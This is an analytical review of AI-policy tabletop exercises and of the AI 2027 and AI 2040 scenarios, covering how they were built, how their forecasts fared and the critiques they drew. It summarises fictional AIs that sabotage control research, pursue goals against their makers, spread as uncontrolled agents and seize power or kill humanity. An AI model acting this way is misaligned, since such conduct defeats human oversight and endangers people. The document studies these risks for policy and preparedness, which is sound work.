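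From these discussions, Predd and colleagues highlighted the government's need to be able to assess advanced AI at home and abroad for itself, and to agree, before a crisis, on a framework for working with the companies. Both recommendations are sensible whichever side of the argument about China is right. The exercise gives no guidance on that argument, because the players' recommendations depended so heavily on what they feared most. Different players could have produced a different majority, as might also have been true in the Cold War Games.

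### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a large cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are still spreading. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues give an unusually full account of who took part.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
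|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and in the third run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Only the last run resembled a meeting of government officials.

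The players could not settle on a response before they knew who was responsible, because each possible culprit called for a different one. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was an uncontrolled AI, they would need to cooperate with China very quickly. So the players looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. RAND's work on robust decision making, which began decades earlier, applies the same idea systematically.

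Once they knew the cause, all four groups wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China. They also wanted to strike back at the AI agents but were unsure how. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines and networks, but they doubted that the government could do this and did not know how it would coordinate with the companies that make and operate them. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by disabling dangerous machines, but others feared that this would destroy equipment the country needed.

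Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to be able to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly, that critical infrastructure needs reliable backups, and that somebody should write a detailed response plan in advance. They present this as an initial view. Their next step was to run more exercises, including some in which players would already have the capabilities that earlier groups asked for.

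### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game on AI, began outside RAND, at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 runs of the game between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Unlike RAND's players, these teams have opponents who can surprise them. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies, some of which depend on earlier discoveries. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and the facilitator then works out the results. Each team has a budget and scores for its military, diplomatic and cyber strength, which affect what it can achieve.

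An interviewer who had not run the games asked the three lead facilitators what they had learned. They recalled that companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it in private, and that teams very often stole each other's AI models or research secrets. Government policy usually came late. Races tended to split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. The facilitators also found role-play limited, since even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

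Forty-three runs are a lot for a game of this kind. But the designers built the game around a race, partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so the race was not something the players discovered. The evidence also comes from the memories of three people who helped develop the game and decided the results of players' actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running the games made the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. The facilitators may have learned something true about AI races, or they may simply have grown used to one story after four years with it. The transport experts in Phadnis's workshops moved towards a scenario after spending just a morning with it. The game was designed mainly for teaching, and its lessons are more useful as hypotheses than as findings.

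### From play to policy

RAND asked the Robot Insurgency players what they needed, and its reports list their answers as possible areas for government investment. It is easy to move too quickly from players' answers in a game to government policy.

RAND chose the players partly for their knowledge of AI or interest in it. It started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other security agencies, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. People who agree to spend two hours on an AI crisis probably take the danger more seriously than the average cabinet member does. Several of the project's donors, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, are also known for funding efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, but a project with different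 funders might have chosen other crises.

An exercise's findings depend on the crisis its designers choose. The main finding of Robot Insurgency is that governments must be able to find out quickly who is behind an attack. The designers hid the attacker's identity in the first half and revealed it in the second, so players were bound to want that information. Similarly, a scenario about an unverified claim to have built AGI will make people ask for better verification. The exercises show that such information would matter if the crisis happened, but not how likely the crisis is. A government that provided everything players asked for in nine scenarios could still be unprepared for a tenth.

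The small number of runs also limits what we can conclude. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China once they knew the cause. If only half of all such groups would want this, four in a row would still do so one time in 16. People in the same room influence each other, so the 50 players provide less evidence than 50 independent people would. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem.

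Without a control group, we can't tell what playing the game contributed. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe a larger exercise on AI and biological threats, with ten runs and 119 participants. The capability players wanted most was better disease surveillance and early warning. The National Intelligence Council had identified late detection as a weak point in 2008, and public health experts had been asking for better surveillance long before that, so players might have given the same answer after reading a two-page briefing.

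Games are much better at revealing gaps. Suppose a player recommends shutting down a certain type of machine, and nobody in the room knows which agency has the legal authority to order it, who would call the manufacturers or whether a plan exists. One run is enough to raise the question, and a government lawyer can answer it afterwards without relying on the game. It doesn't matter that the players were unusual or the crisis unlikely, provided the authority would be useful in other emergencies. A plan may exist that the players had never heard of, especially if most of them are analysts, but it would still be useful to learn that senior officials hadn't heard of it either.

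A written scenario can raise such questions too, but its author can skip them by simply writing "The government shuts down the affected systems." A player who says this in an exercise has to respond when a colleague asks how.

More careful exercises could also test the value of particular measures. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) described a RAND game that researchers could rerun after changing one important variable. RAND could do this with its AI exercises, which are short and cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times. For example, it could randomly give half the groups a reliable report on who launched the attack and see whether their decisions differed. It would be harder to learn whether those decisions would work in a real crisis, because the outcome of a game depends on its designers' beliefs about the world.

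Smith and colleagues do not name any agency that has agreed to write the plans their players wanted. Exercises in Europe had a more direct route into government because all the players were senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe ran the programme with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

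In the scenario, criminals use an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has funded and publicly supported the company that built it, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. Then another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone can download it. The government loses most of the influence it had when dealing with a single company.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis. They had no independent way to check what the developer told them about its model. They also lacked a basic assessment of which public systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. The priorities they identified included agreed thresholds for escalation, technical experts of their own and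 a review of cyber defences.

Shamir and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and real AI-enabled cyberattacks increased sharply that autumn. People carried out these attacks, so they resembled the European scenario more than Robot Insurgency. The three governments could use the attacks to check whether the exercise was useful. Each could ask whether it had set an escalation threshold by September, whether it could assess the models involved without relying on their developers, and whether officials who had played responded faster than colleagues who had not. A good result might not be due to the exercise, because cyber agencies had other reasons to prepare and the officials who agreed to play may already have been the best informed.

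## AI 2027: a dated scenario checked against events

*AI 2027* is a public, dated scenario that draws on lessons from tabletop exercises. Such exercises usually reach only their participants and the readers of a report, but almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. Enough of its dates have now passed to compare it with events.

### The story

Until the end of 2026, the AI systems in the story mostly get better at writing code. By early 2026 they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In early 2027 they can do nearly all the coding at OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, and China steals the company's most advanced model. OpenBrain's systems then do research that produces better systems, which do better research in turn. In about a year the systems go from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning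 they are much better than the best humans at every mental task.

The systems also develop goals that conflict with their makers'. Staff notice that the AIs seem to be sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, and someone leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

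In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AIs. The AIs build successors that share their goals and direct a rapid expansion of robot factories. In 2030, when they no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. This works, although nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

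### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, led the project, and Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not choose an ending in advance. They wrote the events up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded that version and started over. They wrote the race ending first and later added the hopeful one, starting from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that the team added a second ending because they wanted to see what success would involve and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

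The AI 2027 team wrote a detailed scenario because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Writing out the full scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right. They called the task impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war, but thought it worth attempting for the same reason that the US military games out a war over Taiwan.

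Five research supplements accompany the story, some with computer models, but by Lifland's account the models didn't simply produce its dates. Estimates of computing power came early and went straight into the story. By the time the team finished its forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards, moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those forecasts affected the spacing between some milestones, but mainly explained the team's reasoning.

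This is also why the title differs from the authors' expectations. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

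The most likely year for AGI to arrive can come well before the median year. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative chance does not reach 50% until the end of 2030.

### The 2021 scenario

Many people took *AI 2027* seriously because of Kokotajlo's blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted that models would reason in written steps, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He was wrong about other things, such as how effective AI propaganda would be. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the post as a reason to trust the new scenario.

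Kokotajlo's 2021 post is better evidence than Shell's record on the oil shock, because anyone can check the original. But we hear about this post, out of everything people wrote about AI in 2021, because it did well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill, since people were watching it before the results came in. The 2021 post also mostly described what would happen if existing trends continued, whereas the most important events in *AI 2027* happen after AI takes over its own development, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

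### The first grades

In February 2026 the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads compared the scenario's first nine months with reality. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
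| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's value rising from $300 billion to $500 billion in the two months after publication. It took six months, a pace of about a third. Averaging across categories of prediction gave an overall pace of about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the team did not want one subject to dominate.

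Most of the descriptive passages were accurate. Companies released AI agents that could book a trip, though few people used them, and coding agents began to change programmers' work. Some of these predictions were easy, as the team admitted. AI 2027 also predicted that models would no longer produce outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users encouraged them. A few months later, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it.

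In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as their main figure. They thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. As far as they could tell, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power, as it does in the scenario. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much public attention AI would receive.

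The authors graded their own predictions. They published the numbers and reported embarrassing misses, but they also chose which predictions to count. In August they dropped the older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst. Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from dropping them.

### Compared with other forecasters

A pace of 75% compares well with these other forecasts, which underestimated the speed of progress. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. By September the score was 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion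 by July. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

*AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

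That ranking relies on the team's own estimate of 70–90%. And when nearly everyone guesses too low, a deliberately fast scenario will do well even if its authors have no special insight. But forecasters sometimes guessed too high. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, and it was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes forecasters as overshooting, though it argues that they shouldn't change their views much as a result. The scenario was a better guide to these 18 months than most of the alternatives, but we can't tell from one period whether its authors would also notice a slowdown.

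### Stretching the calendar

The team uses the grades to correct its dates. After writing a detailed scenario, it measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline to match.

In AI 2027, the takeoff begins in January 2027, about 21 months after publication, and ends in superintelligence in December 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would begin after about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65) and end after about 49, so it would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

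The takeoff would start in about April 2028 if the team used 58%, the lowest of its category averages, and in about May 2027 if it used 84%, the median of the individual predictions.

Stretching everything by the same factor also assumes that the parts of the scenario slow down together, and they did not. A writer quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average included a figure of only 17% for "uplift", or how much AI was speeding up AI research. The takeoff depends on uplift far more than on a company's valuation, so there was reason to expect a much longer delay than the average implied. A defender of the scenario replied that revenue had since risen above the predicted level.

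The conditions that set the pace can also change. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. When it allowed for this, its forecast for the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Other errors are in the plot, and changing the pace of events would not correct them. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain can slow down because it has a few months to spare. If the leading American companies are less than two months apart, a company that stops for three months will probably fall behind unless its rivals stop too. An official who concluded from the story that one responsible company could gain enough time by slowing down alone would be misled, even if every date were right.

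### The fight over the model

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. It criticizes the forecast for the arrival of a "superhuman coder," an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

One version of the model starts with the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. This was 15 minutes in early 2025, and the team assumed it would double in 4.5 months. The team gave about a 40% chance that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

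Each doubling on that curve takes 10% less time than the last (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on), so the total never exceeds 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). Under the model, AI would therefore complete infinitely long tasks before the end of 2029, even if it had started with tasks lasting a billionth of a second. If every doubling took 4.5 months instead, AI would reach tasks of 256 hours, or about six working weeks, after 45 months.

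Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up is plausible for long tasks. A system that can complete a 100-year task probably needs few new skills to complete a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require many. They admitted that the argument is weaker for shorter tasks, which are the only ones anyone has data on, and that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

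titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. In a second version of the model, the team had fitted a curve to benchmark scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. titotal then drew six curves that could all arguably fit the past data. On one of them the superhuman coder was about a year away, and on another it never came.

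The AI 2027 team also made a mistake in a graph. They published a curve of AI's growing abilities and shared versions of it on social media as their prediction, but it did not come from the model. When Lifland compared it with simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, he agreed that it was unrepresentative. The mistake affected the scenario's grades. By early 2026, progress on METR's task lengths had been 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical one of those runs, so the scenario could be graded as late or about on time depending on which was used.

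The team paid titotal $500 for finding errors and promised corrections. It defended its decision to publish, arguing that the model was the least bad one available and that others could improve it once it was public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the exchange for the same reason. The corrections were one reason Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July. But the revised model still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, so it still supported the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility.

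More recent data support titotal's doubts about the curve. In a typical run that matches the story, AI completes tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd wrote that his own forecast of six hours, a twentieth of that length, seemed on track. However, these measurements become less reliable as AI improves.

### Later, then earlier again

The AI 2027 authors have changed their forecasts considerably since publication. The table shows their median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task. It also shows their dates for an "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

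| Date of forecast | AGI (Kokotajlo) | AGI (Lifland) | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
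| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Newspapers treated the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complained that journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and was now two to three years later. Lifland conceded that the team had not displayed its original medians very prominently.

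By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that coding agents had improved faster than they expected and that the task lengths METR measures were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement required this change, which helps to explain why titotal distrusted a model with so many hand-picked numbers.

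In August, Kokotajlo got similar answers from three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on task length, uplift and revenue, which made him slightly more confident. Three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. The August model had given this less than a 4% chance at best, and the team moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

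It is too early to say that the scenario was right, because 2027 has not begun. The people who wrote it have returned to a date they once favoured, but that doesn't confirm the date. Events do support the scenario's emphasis on coding and AI research as the places where change would come first. The sudden acceleration also shows that stretching the whole timeline by the same factor can fail badly. Uplift was the furthest behind of the scenario's main measures in February, but by November a closely related measure was ahead of schedule.

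The model did worse than the story. The three methods that agreed in August all fed into the same model, and Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for each, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The team could not settle on a cause for the November surprise. It then kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Those were a small and unusual fraction of the runs from a model that had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

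The new evidence is important, but it is one estimate about one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.2. The team used the same figure for May, so there would have been no recent jump.

A planner who followed Kokotajlo's median would have slowed preparations in 2025 and sped them up again in 2026. Preparing for any date between 2027 and 2035 would have required much less change to the plan.

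### One path among many

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the scenario conceivable but says that events are vastly more likely to go some other way. That is true of any story with so many steps, and the AI 2027 team agrees. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to get the main developments right and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

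Readers can't tell which parts are which. The death of almost everyone is the most memorable event in the story, and the press put it in headlines, but the ending makes it look much more certain than the writers thought it was. Lifland thinks it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, even after taking control, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the story.

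A vivid story can also keep readers from considering alternatives. The team tried to prevent this by offering prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. He also thought the title had led people to focus too much on the year. The second ending helps only a little, because in both endings AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year, and the United States and China make a deal over their AI systems. Shell's planners made a similar mistake in 1998, when they assumed globalisation in both of their scenarios. A government that prepared for both endings of *AI 2027* would still have no plan for a world in which AI progress takes twenty years, or in which dozens of countries have equally good systems.

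AI 2027 gives critics something definite to argue with, and nobody had written a comparable story before it. These are good reasons for publishing the scenario, but they don't justify relying on it alone.

### Can a race story start a race?

A scenario can help bring about what it describes. If officials in Washington read that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, and that China is a few months behind, they may conclude that America must go faster. Chinese officials would see this and speed up too, so fear of a race would have started one even if neither side had planned it.

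Marcus called *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe AGI is close will give the companies more money to build it.

*AI 2027* was not meant to encourage a race. Its authors said it was not a recommendation, and in one of its endings racing leads to human extinction. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which openly calls for a slowdown. But the warning against racing persuades only readers who believe that the AIs would turn against their makers. A reader who accepts that there is a race but doubts that the AIs would turn is left with a reason to try to win. Some players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise reasoned this way.

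JD Vance, the US vice president, gave an answer in an interview that fits this worry. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some readers concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him. Others were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Vance could have given the same answer without reading the scenario, since American policymakers had for years treated technology as a contest with China.

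The race to build AGI began well before *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within about five years, and their companies were spending accordingly. *AI 2027* may have strengthened some readers' belief in a race and other readers' support for slowing down. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could randomly assign people to read the race ending, the slowdown ending or neither, and ask what policy they support.

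### Who read it, and what they did

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vance read *AI 2027*, while TechCentral.ie writes only that he "appeared to reference" it when discussing competition with China. Kokotajlo's colleagues gave talks about the scenario at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, followed it closely enough to be angry when its dates moved back.

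These accounts include no government or company decision that changed because of the scenario. Marcus comes closest, writing that the United States has built its entire national AI policy around the idea that AGI is near. His evidence is that themes from the scenario turned up in Washington's talking points after its authors appeared on podcasts popular with the White House. But AI companies were promoting the same idea, so we can't attribute the policy to *AI 2027*.

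At least one organisation used the scenario to support a policy it already wanted. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* presents the scenario alongside a call for national security audits of advanced AI systems, which the organisation had already recommended to the Trump administration. The organisation was also not independent of the scenario, because its founder, Thomas Larsen, is one of *AI 2027*'s five authors.

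Krishnan's anger shows a drawback of putting a year in the title. He seems to have thought the authors expected AGI in 2027, though most of them had always thought it would probably come later. An adviser who feels misled may listen less closely to the next warning. That warning came within a year, when the authors' forecasts returned to 2027 and they called for an urgent pause.

The best-supported effect of *AI 2027* is on individual careers. Lifland thinks many people now entering AI safety found the field through the scenario and have a clearer idea of the danger because of it. titotal has also seen people base life decisions on it, and considers that the worst thing about its success.

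## AI scenarios that do not predict: AI 2040 and sets of contrasting futures

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario about what it thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Readers can't test a recommendation by waiting to see whether it happens, so they have to ask whether the plan would work, whether governments could adopt it and whether something else would be better.

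### How Plan A works

In the story, AI keeps improving through 2027 and 2028 but does not yet automate programming. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five options. Kokotajlo explained these options in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race |
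| C | Slows down by a few months, as far as its lead over China allows |
| B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down |

The president chooses Plan A. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text but is not listed as a co-author, describes the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can jointly decide who receives new ones. They trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

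The team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, so it had to work out what a government could do with the other 1.5%. It estimates that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to build a dangerously powerful AI. That limits how long the slowdown can safely last, which the team might not have noticed if it had simply called for a pause.

They also had to decide how much the inspectors could reveal. Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, while some co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough. Publishing helps outside researchers spot dangerous methods or hidden biases, but it also helps secret projects. One of the co-authors estimated the trade-off in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*.

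| What inspectors can pass on | AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| An occasional yes or no | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's guesses, but they show what a government would give up by choosing secrecy.

The number of chips keeps growing during the slowdown in AI 2040, so if the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would race with far more computing power than they had at the start. AI 2040 calls this problem "dry tinder" and proposes building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could then threaten the other's new computers, and the owner would destroy them before they could be captured. AI 2040 considers more distant sites but says they would make a war over the data centres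 more likely or leave the computers intact.

In the early 2030s the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. They stop mid-decade, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. Many AIs, closely guarded and watching one another, work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs share their goals, they let AIs control things like nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows.

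### What the authors learned

The clearest change so far is in the authors' own advice. In the story, the United States negotiates with China before it seriously regulates its own companies. After hearing from readers, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wished they had reversed the order. China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already made sacrifices at home, and an AI breakthrough might come during the talks.

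This second reason has become more pressing. The agreement in the story starts in 2029. When Kokotajlo gave the interview in July 2026, he thought there was a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. By November, he and several colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If these forecasts are right, the plan would probably start too late.

A faster start would be possible but expensive. Inspectors could visit data centres and confirm that the machines were switched off, which needs no new technology. Kokotajlo estimated that a crash programme would then need six to 18 months to build data centres that both sides could monitor. If companies developed the monitoring equipment in advance, most existing centres could keep serving customers in the meantime. He estimated that developing and making the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars.

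The team has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, roughly ten of them on Plan A. The Plan A games ended better on average. In about two of them, the players limited computing power without finding out what companies were using it for. They made little progress on alignment, a new American government lifted the limits, and AI took over. In another game the AIs were safely under control, but the American president used them to become a dictator.

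These games support the argument for inspecting research as well as counting chips, though ten games is a very small sample. They did not test whether the two countries would reach an agreement, because the players began with an informal one.

### Why study an unlikely plan?

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimate the agreement would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply only about a 2–8% chance that the agreement happens and stays healthy for a decade.

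The published figures vary a little. 80,000 Hours gives 5–20%, but that is for Plan A "or something like it", which is easier to achieve than Plan A itself. The text also kept changing, and Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) mentions revisions as late as 23 September.

A plan can be worth considering even if it is unlikely to be used, just as hospitals plan for fires they don't expect. Alexander argues that major political change happens in crises, when governments turn to whatever plausible plan is ready. But we still need to know how much better the world would do with the plan than without it.

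*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% with a crude slowdown that only limits computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% estimate depends on everything going to plan. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even with Plan A.

Suppose the agreement has a 50% chance of lasting, and a 95% chance of leading to a great future if it lasts. Even if every failed agreement ends in disaster, the overall chance of a great future is 47.5%, more than twice the 20% for no slowdown. For someone who accepts these numbers, Plan A is clearly worth trying.

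For someone less worried about AI, the same calculation can come out the other way. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a case in which the risk of extinction without a deal is only 10%, because a shortage of computing power prevents a sudden acceleration. If we treat that as a 90% chance of a good future, Plan A is an improvement only if things still go well after more than 85% of failed agreements (half of 95% plus half of 85% is 90%). That is unlikely if a failed agreement leaves behind enough computers to cause the acceleration that the shortage would have prevented. Whether Plan A helps in this case therefore depends on whether the two countries actually destroy their new data centres.

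So whether to try Plan A depends more on how dangerous AI is without it than on whether its odds are 3% or 15%. The odds matter more to a funder deciding what to support. By the co-author's figures, and assuming a failed agreement leaves the world no worse off than if nobody had tried, Plan A raises the chance of a great future from 20% to 57.5%. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely would add about 0.4 points to that chance. Suppose a modest law would add five points if it passed. If the same campaign could make that law ten percentage points more likely to pass, it would add 0.5 points and be the better investment.

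Plan A is worked out in more detail than the easier options. *Additional research for Plan A* invites other people to write scenarios for less desirable plans that might be easier to carry out. Until someone does, campaigners will find it hard to know whether Plan A is the best use of their time.

Some of the preparations would be useful under several plans. Kokotajlo wants the government to hire AI experts, track chips and protect whistleblowers. A government could do all of this without believing that China will ever sign an agreement.

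### The argument over politics

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Alexander acknowledges that America makes only good choices in the story, but the authors tried to make other countries behave realistically. They think China would agree because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

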